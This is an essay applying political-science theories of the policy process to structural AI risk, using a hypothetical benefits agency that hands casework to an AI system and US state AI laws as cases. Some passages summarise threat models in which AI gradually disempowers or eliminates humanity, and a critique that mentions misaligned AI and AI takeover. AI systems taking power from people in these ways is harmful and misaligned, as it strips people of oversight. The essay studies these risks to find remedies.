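# Using theories of the policy process to find who could act on structural AI risks

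## What structural AI risks are and what theories of the policy process explain

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from the way artificial intelligence changes incentives and institutions. This harm can occur without an accident or a malicious user. A company, a ministry and a court can each have sound reasons for relying a little more on AI, but together their decisions can leave people with less say over their work, their government and their culture. Because no one chose that result, it isn't obvious who has a duty to prevent it.

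Political scientists have spent decades studying how problems come to governments' attention, and why some lead to new policy while others go unaddressed for years. Their explanations are called theories of the policy process. They built these theories on cases such as nuclear power, air pollution, smoking and state lotteries, long before AI became a common concern. The theories explain who acts on a problem, through which institutions and when, which most writing on structural AI risk does not.

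### Accidents, misuse and structure

The usual definition of structural AI risk goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant a person using AI unethically, for instance to make a fake video of a politician. An accident meant a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last link in a chain of causes, and so to remedies that address that link: ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology, and punishment of the culprit.

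Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to look further back along the causal chain, and they use the First World War as a historical example. Europe's trains ran as designed and no one misused them. But on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to start and widen the war.

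Structural risks differ from misuse and accident risks in how much they depend on one agent's behaviour. If a criminal obeyed the law or an engineer took more care, the chance of harm from misuse or an accident would fall a good deal, but the chance of harm from a structural risk would stay roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

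AI and its surroundings influence each other. Better sensors and data analysis might let one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, which would give both a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Surroundings can also cause what looks like a purely technical failure. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The case also shows that an event may not fit just one of the three labels. Bad intent, incompetence and incentives usually mix, and calling a risk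 structural means that incentives are the main cause.

If one person's better conduct would not help, a remedy has to change the conduct of many people together. Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected legislatures, agencies and courts to do this, and they thought the biggest obstacle was usually that regulators lack money and competence. They wrote that any collective rule requires the parties to define the problem in roughly the same way, agree which conduct is unacceptable, and have both the technology to detect violations and enough political power to punish them. They left it to others to explain how a government comes to have these things, and they asked for social scientists and historians to join the work.

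### How people could lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of a structural AI risk. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. The paper argues that large social systems currently serve human interests fairly well, both because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even regimes that committed mass murder relied on people, which left people some influence and meant that regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

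AI makes economies and states less dependent on people. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply, employers and officials come under pressure to use them, and those who refuse lose ground to those who adopt them. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Problems in one system also spread to others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on shaping law and public opinion. At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly lead to human extinction.

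None of this requires an AI system to seek power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the early years might go. The first adopters succeed, which draws in competitors. Only later might government officials find that they do not understand the systems running key services well enough to change them.

The premise that today's institutions serve people fairly well can be disputed. The profile acknowledges wars and pollution but points to longer lives and greater wealth. The argument can still hold if institutions serve people less well than the profile claims, because it only requires that institutions treat people better when they depend on people than when they don't.

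*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or disempower humanity, treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence over consequential decisions and can never realistically regain it. Even then, people could remain numerous and prosperous. The same condition is useful for much smaller losses of influence, because it separates losses that a government can still reverse from those it cannot.

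### Remedies without an owner

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. The first is to measure the problem, with metrics of human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics and plans for spotting warning signs. The second is to limit AI's influence through rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue that AI generates, and cultural norms that favour human agency. The third is to strengthen human influence through sturdier democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests while remaining competitive. The fourth is to research how to align whole systems, so that a society of many people and many AI systems stays in line with human values.

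These proposals hardly ever say who would carry them out. A tax on AI revenue needs a finance ministry to draft it and a majority to pass it over the opposition of the companies that would pay. A rule on human oversight could come from a legislature, a regulator or a court, and each would write a different rule. No office is responsible for "cultural norms". Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. 80,000 Hours calls the best interventions unclear and recommends more research, but the four organisations it lists as places to do that research are research groups and a funder, none of which has legal authority. This gap matters more if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, companies that gain from AI will use their growing wealth to influence the state, because a remedy that needs the state then becomes harder to obtain each year.

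General news outlets now cover gradual disempowerment, but their coverage also leaves open who could act on it. In October 2026 CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarised the story for the technology site Futurism and quoted Jay Chooi, the head of a company that evaluates robots in the workplace. Chooi ranks gradual disempowerment as his top worry and says that many people feel powerless because solving it takes "a whole-of-society approach", which doesn't specify who would fund or organise the work.

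### Could governments simply wait?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, grants that competition could take power from most people but disputes that it would take power from everyone. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what the people responsible for them want, humans still own the capital, so the income from AI labour goes to human owners or governments tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them if they were losing control, so the post doubts that they would let it happen. On this view, the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans, and people who study AI risk already worry about both. The post guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about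 ten times less likely than either of those.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxation work only while a state enforces them, so people who live on dividends and transfers instead of wages depend far more on the state's goodwill. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf gave the example of a pensioner, who may starve if the pension stops, while someone who loses their savings but can still work does not. Kulveit also doubted that formal power stays real. British officials still collect customs in the name of the king, who has little say over the money, and an AI system that works for an institution would serve the institution more than its nominal head. Another reader fairly objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and execution, not gradually. That weakens the analogy but not the point about enforcement.

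People still disagree about whether the last few powerful people would also lose control. For anyone looking for a government to act, this dispute matters less than it seems, because both sides think that most people could lose influence without anyone seizing it. The post's other argument matters more in practice. Its author writes that a coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but that a slow loss of influence gives people time to watch what happens and respond with better knowledge than they have today, so most of the work can wait.

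Waiting is sensible only if someone will be watching, will have the authority to act and will use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", with feedback loops that only make matters worse. Real societies, Jedlička argues, debate new technologies, form movements and counter-movements, and take different paths in different countries. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

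The complaint is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure on one system spills into the others. But they discuss pressures in general and don't name any particular union, audit office or parliamentary committee. Jedlička adds the missing opposition, but also at the scale of whole societies. Finding out who could act on a particular piece of evidence requires studying a specific case at a smaller scale.

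### The casework example

In a hypothetical case, a national benefits agency employs caseworkers to decide claims for disability and housing support. In the first year the agency buys an AI system that summarises each file and drafts a decision, and a caseworker reads the file, corrects the draft and signs it. The drafts are good, and caseworkers sign nearly all of those for simple claims unchanged, so in the third year managers let the system approve simple claims by itself. Two years later they let it refuse claims as well, and a caseworker reviews the decision only if the claimant complains. Each step saves money, and each time the finance ministry cuts the staff budget by the same amount. The agency stops training recruits, and experienced caseworkers retire.

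By the tenth year, the remaining employees manage the supplier's contract and answer complaints with explanations the system generates. A researcher then reports that nobody at the agency could decide a disputed claim from the case file, check whether the system applies the law correctly, or keep payments going if the supplier withdrew.

No part of the system has failed, and it may well make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did in the first year. A more cautious manager in year three would have missed a savings target and delayed the change by a budget round or two, so the case meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. The harm is that claimants can no longer get a competent person to reconsider a refusal, and that Parliament no longer has an independent way of learning from the agency whether its amendments to the benefit rules took effect.

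The sequence resembles a causal chain in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026), in which institutions come to treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and delegate more to machines, delegation erodes human capacity, and without that capacity nobody can contest what the machines decide. Sahoo sets the chain in 2049, after the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities, and concludes that the loss of capacity is irreversible. A benefits agency could go through most of the same chain without such AI, but its loss would probably be reversible. A determined government could bring back retired caseworkers and train new ones, though this would take several years and a great deal of money. The loss is therefore not permanent by the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, at least while some of the retired caseworkers are alive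 and willing to return.

This finding is modest enough that a person who thinks the extinction argument far-fetched can still want the agency to keep some staff who know the job. It also exposes a weakness in the advice to wait. The loss is slow and in principle visible, as those who advise waiting suppose, but the caseworkers, who were best placed to see it, have left.

### Three theories of policy change

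Political scientists use three terms to trace where such a finding could go. A policy subsystem consists of the officials, groups and experts who regularly deal with one policy field. The benefits agency's subsystem would include the welfare ministry, the legislators on the relevant committee, claimants' charities, public-sector unions, software suppliers and some academics. A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as a legislature, court, regulator or local council. An advocacy coalition consists of people and organisations that share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over years to turn them into policy.

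The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed from the late 1980s, takes the subsystem as its unit of analysis. Coalitions are held together by policy core beliefs about how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should deal with it. A civil servant, a charity director and a journalist can belong to the same coalition. Core beliefs seldom change, so coalitions tend to stay stable for a decade or more, and new evidence more often changes the details of what a coalition wants than which side it takes. A researcher with the benefits finding will therefore probably persuade few opponents, and has a better chance with a coalition whose beliefs the finding already fits.

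Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out punctuated equilibrium theory in 1993 to explain why policy stays stable for long periods and then changes greatly in short bursts. Political leaders can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest to specialists, who usually share a policy image, a common understanding of what the issue is about and whether it is good or bad. For the benefits system, one such image would be "efficient modern administration". Policy changes when a rival image takes hold, or when the losers in one venue take the issue to another, and attention then rises suddenly. Institutional friction, the effort it takes to get any decision through an institution's rules, makes both the stability and the bursts more extreme.

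Diffusion models explain how a policy spreads from one government to others. This research goes back to Jack Walker's 1969 work on the American states. Governments learn from each other's results, compete for business and residents, imitate places they admire, or yield to pressure from a higher level of government. For example, one province might require its benefits office to keep enough trained staff to decide a sample of claims by hand. Whether its neighbours did the same would depend partly on whether the rule worked, but also on how cheap and visible it was.

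Some narrower ideas cover what these three leave out. Subsystem shopping means attaching a new issue to the existing policy field where it will meet least opposition, and venue shopping means looking for the institution most likely to decide in one's favour. A causal story is an explanation of what caused a problem and so who is responsible for it. An epistemic community is a network of experts with shared values, causal beliefs and standards of evidence who advise governments. Such a network could agree on the metrics of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues want. Policy entrepreneurs are people who spend time, money or reputation to get a particular policy adopted. Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, through the groups and expectations it creates.

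A researcher who holds the benefits finding and wants someone to act on it meets the following questions, roughly in this order.

| Question | Theory or concept | What an answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| In which policy field should the researcher raise the finding? | Subsystem shopping | One named field, with reasons to expect less opposition there than elsewhere |
| Who in that field would adopt it? | Advocacy coalition framework | A list of coalitions, the core beliefs of each, and the part of the finding that fits them |
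| When will the government pay attention? | Punctuated equilibrium theory | Conditions that make a burst of attention more likely, without a date |
| Which institution should decide? | Venue shopping | A ranking of legislatures, regulators, courts and local bodies by their powers and likely sympathy |
| How should advocates explain a harm without a villain? | Causal stories | A short account that names a cause and a body able to remove it |
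| Which experts could agree on the evidence? | Epistemic communities | A network of specialists and a measure they all accept |
| Who will do the pressing? | Policy entrepreneurs | Particular people or posts, with what each could spend and hope to gain |
| Which measures will other governments copy? | Diffusion models | A measure, its likely early adopters and the reason others would follow |
| What will the first policy do to later ones? | Policy feedback | The groups that gain or lose by it, and what they will defend or attack |

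The order can change. If no coalition in the chosen field has a use for the finding, the researcher has to go back and try another field. A court case already under way may decide the venue before anyone has thought about coalitions.

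## Choosing the policy field in which to raise the finding

Before anyone can act on the finding about the benefits agency, the researcher has to decide what kind of problem it is. A labour committee would treat it as a problem of lost jobs. Welfare officials would worry about claimants who cannot get a refusal reconsidered, and civil rights lawyers would ask whether the system refuses some groups more often than others. National security officials might care only that a supplier, perhaps a foreign one, could stop the payments.

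The choice of policy field also affects which party loyalties shape legislators' response to the finding. Legislators have argued about unions and policing for decades, and most have already taken a side when they hear testimony. A finding presented to them as a labour issue becomes part of the existing dispute over unions, whatever the researcher intended.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) introduced the term "subsystem shopping" for this choice of field. It differs from venue shopping, which is the choice of institution, such as whether to take a labour dispute to a legislature, a regulator or a court. A single legislature could address the casework finding in a labour bill or in a bill about government computing. The choice of field is unusually wide for AI, because AI touches many fields and did not clearly belong to any of them when American states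 began to legislate.

### A survey of state legislators

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues followed up an earlier email experiment by inviting 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI. Only about 2% took part (129 offices in 44 states), and staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. Those who replied probably care more about AI policy than those who didn't, so the survey may overstate support for regulation. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators. Only about 43 Democrats answered, so a ten-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance. The survey also took place before ChatGPT was released.

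Of those who replied, 65% preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. About 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with Democrats only six points ahead of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about what government should do. Formal regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans, just over half of whom wanted governments to monitor and encourage without binding rules. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support legislation to increase the government's own AI expertise, which is a problem for anyone whose remedy is more trained staff. These differences over government's role were statistically significant.

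The gap between Democrats and Republicans also varied by field. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. The figures were 30% and 18% for the automation of labour, and 53% and 48% for personalised recommendations, such as those on social media.

### Five laws in three states

Jacobson and colleagues then traced how five regulatory laws passed, treating two from Illinois as a single case. They read the bills' histories and the testimony, and counted votes.

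The earliest came from Idaho in 2019 and dealt with pretrial risk tools, which score how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime and which judges can use when they set bail. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would originally have banned any such algorithm until tests showed it to be "free of bias", meaning that it predicted equally well, with balanced error rates, for groups that discrimination law protects and for everyone else. One legislator disputed that the tools took race or nationality into account at all. The state's criminal defence lawyers objected that cash bail was more unfair and that the tools would help to replace it. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, settled for transparency instead. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) dropped the test for bias, but it opened the tools' data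 and documents to the public, let defendants see how their scores were calculated and ended trade-secret claims over the material. According to the roll calls in LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019), the House first passed the amended bill by 66 to 2, and the later votes were unanimous, 33 to 0 in the Senate and 60 to 0 in the House.

Jacobson and colleagues explain the result mainly by the new definition of the problem. Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, puts more weight on the remedy, recalling that resistance was strongest when users of the tools all but admitted that the tools could not pass the test for bias, which meant the bill would have abolished them. The two explanations are hard to separate because the argument about bias and the test were removed from the bill at the same time.

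The bill had an unusual mix of supporters. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade body for bail insurers whose business the tools threatened, helped draft it. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) backed it, with amendments, as a measure against racial bias. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), written for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation, rated it favorably for making government more open. An ACLU witness also told legislators about a lawsuit against Idaho over its use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. That example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it broadened the subject from criminal justice to the state's use of technology in general.

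Illinois instead moved from an easy subject to a harder one. Its 2019 law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019) records that it passed 58 to 0 and 115 to 0, after a first House vote of 101 to 3. In 2021 Democrats sponsored an amendment under which employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they accept and reject. The party divide that Jacobson and colleagues see emerging here was small. LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021) gives votes of 112 to 5 and 43 to 11, and the House took the bill on its consent calendar, which legislatures generally keep for uncontroversial business. FastDemocracy's *Video Interview Demographic* (2021) lists among the five opponents Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican who had praised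 the 2019 bill for protecting individuals.

Colorado's 2021 insurance bill clearly divided Democrats and Republicans. It barred insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed it or wanted radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021), and the bill passed 21 to 14 in the Senate and 41 to 23 in the House, which Jacobson and colleagues count as a party-line vote. The insurance commissioner writes the rules and may investigate insurers and use their documents in legal action, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*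 (2021), so Jacobson and colleagues understate the law when they describe it as self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement.

A year later, some outspoken opponents of the insurance bill voted for tougher rules on facial recognition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) requires public agencies to give notice and test the technology before they use it, train its operators, and have a person meaningfully review any decision with serious consequences for an individual. Police may use it for continuous surveillance only if they meet one of several conditions, such as holding a warrant or needing it to develop leads in an investigation. Schools could not sign new contracts for it until July 2025. The final votes were 28 to 7 in the Senate and 53 to 12 in the House.

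Six academics gave evidence on the facial recognition bill, all in favour. Only the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, opposed it outright, while the police chiefs' association asked for amendments (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For SB22-113*, 2022). Jacobson and colleagues credit the academics, the divisions among users and the pairing of schools with policing, which kept the bill from becoming another fight about crime. One case cannot show which of these mattered most. Not every vote against the bill came from dislike of regulation. The Senate's Republican leader, Chris Holbert, told the Denver Gazette (2022) that schools should never use facial recognition and that the bill only paused it.

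### Why AI bills turn partisan

Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can divide the parties. How advocates define the problem matters because the parties already disagree about racial bias, but mostly not about unreadable "black box" systems. The policy tool matters because some Republicans see even a duty to report, with no penalty attached, as a burden on business, while few object to notice and consent. The choice of witnesses matters because Republicans in the survey placed far more importance on listening to private companies than Democrats did, though both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on AI's social and ethical effects. Finally, the policy field matters because a bill becomes part of the existing disputes in the field its sponsors attach it to.

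The policy field seems to be more a result of the complaint, the remedy and the example than a separate cause. Idaho's bill started in the judiciary committee and ended in the criminal code, so it never formally changed field. Its supporters moved it in practice by changing those three things. A researcher can move a finding the same way, without waiting for a legislature to create a committee on AI.

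The evidence for the four triggers is limited because every bill in the study became law, and most AI bills do not. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) counted 260 measures in that year's legislative sessions, of which 22 had passed by late June. In Colorado alone, according to CAID (2026), legislators have introduced more than 108 AI bills since 2021 and enacted thirteen core AI laws. Sponsors of failed bills may have talked about transparency just as much, in which case doing so did not help. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out bills that party conflict killed, but they chose enacted bills because those leave fuller records of debate. The study can therefore help explain how a dispute turns partisan, but it is nearly useless for estimating a bill's chances of passing.

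Party control complicates the comparison too. Colorado's Democrats had the votes to pass the insurance bill alone, so conflict did them little harm. In Idaho, where Republicans dominated the legislature, a bill that split the parties over race would probably have failed.

Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cross-party work has shrunk since 2022, as AI developers organise their lobbying and disputes fall into familiar patterns. Some opportunity remains. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of the AI laws enacted in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% in 2025, and that both parties increasingly work on the same topics. However, the share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11% to 7%.

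### Easy votes and weak laws

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that leaving the problem vague can help get a first regulation passed, but the resulting law is usually weak. Idaho's sponsors won nearly every vote, but their bill lost its bias test. In Illinois, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, opposed the 2019 consent law because it gave employers "a way out", as quoted in TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. Flowers feared that once applicants had consented, employers could stop worrying about whom the software rejected. Jacobson and colleagues use the term pseudo-consensus for agreement reached by leaving the problem vague. Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it holds off stronger rules, and Democrats because they hope to add stronger rules later.

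Colorado's facial recognition law is the exception, since it imposed demanding requirements and still won votes from both parties. But it regulated public agencies, so few private companies had a reason to oppose it.

Vague warnings may also be losing their appeal. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who sponsored that state's AI law, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* that red and blue states disagree mostly about regulating what AI "could theoretically do". A legislator who thinks this way will have little patience for a general warning about human influence, but may respond to a documented failure at one agency.

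### Three fields for the casework finding

The casework finding could be raised in labour, welfare or the newer field of government use of AI. The survey had no questions about welfare, so the estimate of party conflict in that field is a judgement based on the long history of disputes over benefits.

| Field | What the problem becomes | Who would turn up | Likely party conflict | Likely first measure |
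|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Software replaced caseworkers | Public-sector unions, the agency as employer | Moderate to high | Consultation before job cuts |
| Welfare | Claimants cannot get a refusal reconsidered | Claimants' charities, the welfare ministry | High | A right to human review |
| Government use of AI | The state cannot check or replace a system it depends on | Academics, auditors, technology officials, suppliers | Lower | Regular tests of what staff can still do |

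Raising the finding in labour policy would bring organised allies, and the survey's gap between the parties on automation was small enough to be due to chance. But labour disputes tend to end in remedies for workers. The agency could give generous redundancy pay, satisfy the union and remain just as unable to decide a claim. The union also has few members there to defend, because most of the caseworkers have already left.

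Welfare policy is closer to the people who suffer the harm. But a debate about refused claims soon becomes a debate about how generous benefits should be, and the agency could truthfully answer that the system makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did. A right to human review would also do little while nobody at the agency can carry out a review.

Government use of AI is the best of the three fields for raising the finding. Legislators who distrust the state and those who want to protect public services can both object to an agency that cannot explain or replace its own system. Idaho's Medicaid testimony suggests that a story about benefits can win over sceptics, and Colorado's law already has the main parts of a remedy: testing, training and human review. Academics also have influence with both parties in this field, which helps a researcher who raises the finding.

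The field has weaknesses. Nobody in the casework example has the money, lobbyists and threatened business that Idaho's bail insurers had, so the researcher would need claimants' charities to supply witnesses. The finance ministry has already cut the money needed to keep trained staff, and the survey suggests many Republicans would resist building up government expertise. Also, the evidence comes from American state legislatures, but the agency answers to a parliament. A government with a parliamentary majority can pass a bill without opposition votes, so cross-party support would matter mainly for keeping the law after a change of government.

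Disclosure alone would not be enough, though it satisfied Idaho's legislators. A Boise State University professor was waiting to study Idaho's data, but published documents would not teach anyone at the agency to decide a claim. The researcher should therefore leave open who is to blame but specify the remedy exactly. For instance, trained staff could decide a random sample of claims each year from the files, without using the system. The agency could then publish how many claims they completed and how often their decisions differed from the system's.

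Welfare might become the better field if one party had a secure majority and cared about claimants, as Colorado's Democrats cared about insurance customers. This is because welfare charities would press for a stronger law, and its sponsors would not need the other party's votes.

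## Mapping the coalitions that could adopt the finding

The researcher with the benefits finding now needs people in the chosen field, government use of AI, who want the finding and can act on it. Political scientists have used the advocacy coalition framework in more than two hundred studies to identify such people.

### Beliefs, coordination and openings for change

*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes how the framework had developed since Sabatier's 1988 article. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a policy field, so people filter what they hear through beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs are basic values that apply to every subject, such as a preference for a small state. Policy core beliefs concern one field, such as the view that automation is the right way to run a benefits service. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as which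 claims a caseworker should review, and people tend to give these up first. A finance official with all three beliefs might therefore accept an annual test of the agency's staff without ever doubting automation.

People who share policy core beliefs become a coalition only when they also coordinate, which can range from swapping information to drawing up and carrying out a joint plan. Most fields have between one and five coalitions, and sometimes one dominates for decades because its opponents are disorganised. Coalitions draw on six resources: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. Policy brokers, who are somewhat separate from the coalitions, care most about limiting conflict and reaching a reasonable solution.

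Policy can change after an event outside the field, such as a recession, or after a failure or scandal inside it, where people assign blame more readily. It can also change when a coalition learns from experience and permanently revises its beliefs, or when rivals negotiate an agreement. Negotiation usually needs a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present policy unacceptable and neither can take the matter to another institution. In all four cases, some coalition still has to exploit the opening. A higher level of government can also impose a change that the field's dominant coalition would never have chosen.

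### What reviews of the framework found

*Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications of the framework. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed another 161, by authors from 25 countries. *Policy Change* (Pierce, Peterson and Hicks, 2020) examined 67 articles about policy change, which describe 148 policy processes. Policy changed in 131 of these and stayed the same in 17. The counts below come from Knowt's study notes on that article, also titled *Policy Change*, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

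| What the articles identified | 131 cases of change | 17 cases without change |
|---|---|---|
| Event outside the field | 78 (60%) | 10 (59%) |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 2 (12%) |
| Change imposed from above | 20 (15%) | 0 |
| Event inside the field | 13 (10%) | 1 (6%) |
| A minority coalition mobilised | 81 (62%) | 8 (47%) |
| Events confirmed the dominant coalition's beliefs | 32 (24%) | 10 (59%) |

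Outside shocks were as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed, which should discourage anyone who plans to wait for a crisis. The largest difference, in the last row, is directly relevant to the benefits agency. If the AI system makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did, each year's error figures will confirm what the managers already believe.

Seventeen cases are very few, however, and political scientists are more likely to write about a policy that changed than about one that didn't. The people who wrote the articles were also using the framework, so they looked for the causes it lists. They called only 28 of the 131 changes major, and 18 of those followed an outside event. Fifty-four of the changes were in environment and energy, ten in social welfare, and four in science and technology. In the ten welfare cases, the articles identified outside events seven times, learning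 six times and negotiation once, which gives the researcher little reason to expect a bargain.

### How to draw the map

The first job is to list everyone who has tried to influence the field over the past ten years or so, including officials, journalists and consultants as well as lobby groups. Records of testimony and public consultations supply most of the names, and software can help extract them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from American federal agencies, kept 2,664 substantial ones, and sorted the commenters into six types, from individuals to trade associations. They used a language model to extract the names and sources, but in a test it missed about a third of the commenters' affiliations, so a person should check the affiliations.

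Consultation records also leave out some groups. When the Australian government asked for views on AI, 106 firms replied but only 65 non-profit organisations, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). A claimants' charity with two policy staff may never make a submission. The researcher should add such groups by hand and interview them.

The next step is coding, which means recording what each person or organisation believes in a form that allows comparison. Questions about how serious the problem is, what causes it and who is responsible for it cover the policy core. For the benefits case, another question might be whether the agency needs staff who can decide claims without the system. Two people should code the same documents separately and compare results, because a vague statement about "responsible AI" will fit almost any answer. It also helps to record how widely each actor works.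 *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors* (2026) separates actors who are active in many policy sectors from those who concentrate on one. A benefits charity, for example, may know nothing about AI policy but still hold the firmest views on the case.

Joint letters, common funders, shared staff and identical wording are better evidence of coordination than shared beliefs alone. Tran and colleagues removed near-identical comments from their collection because earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. But the duplicates are worth keeping when mapping coalitions, because they show who organised whom.

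The researcher can then rate each coalition on the six resources, say from 0 to 3, without adding up the scores, because public sympathy does not enable a charity to issue a regulation. A mention in an official document does not prove influence either. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, partly to protect the rule in court.

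The last group to identify is the brokers. They are most likely to be committee chairs, senior auditors or respected former officials, particularly anyone whom rival groups both invite to speak. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected that evidence that fails to persuade opponents can still affect policy by changing a broker's mind, so a researcher with time for only a few meetings should probably hold some of them with brokers.

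### Why future claimants have no lobby

A map drawn this way will show suppliers and ministries in detail but omit the people most at risk. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped win it, each member does best by letting the others do the work. Suppose a remedy is worth V in total, shared equally among n people, and one person's effort costs c and raises the chance of success by p. A self-interested person takes part only if pV/n is greater than c.

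Suppose that keeping trained caseworkers would be worth £20 million a year to a million claimants, or £20 each, and would cost the software supplier £2 million in fees. If one claimant's letter raised the chance of keeping the caseworkers by one in ten thousand, writing it would be worth a fifth of a penny to that claimant. The supplier would bear its whole loss alone, so if a lobbyist charging £200,000 had a 30% chance of preventing that loss, hiring one would be worth £600,000. The claimants' gain is ten times the supplier's loss, yet only the supplier has a reason to organise.

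The gap is even larger for a structural risk, because many of the people who will need a competent caseworker in eight years are healthy and employed today. They don't know that they will make a claim, and because expertise is lost slowly, there is no particular day on which they could object.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few gain and many lose a little, the few usually get their way quietly. When costs and benefits both fall on a few, organised groups compete over the outcome, and when both are spread widely, the outcome depends on public opinion. The casework remedy mostly belongs to the fourth type, in which many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. Such policies sometimes pass, usually because somebody presses for them on behalf of people who are not organised.

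Weible and Nohrstedt give three reasons why coalitions form in spite of Olson's argument. Shared beliefs make cooperation easier, members can choose a weak form of it, and people in a bitter dispute exaggerate the power and malice of their opponents (the "devil shift"), which makes not taking part seem dangerous. The devil shift does little to bring people together against a harm that nobody intended. A fairly loose alliance of organisations that already exist for other reasons will therefore have to adopt the finding. That may be enough, since the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) reports that loosely affiliated coalitions may need less ideological agreement than those whose members work together constantly.

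### Six American factions, or two coalitions

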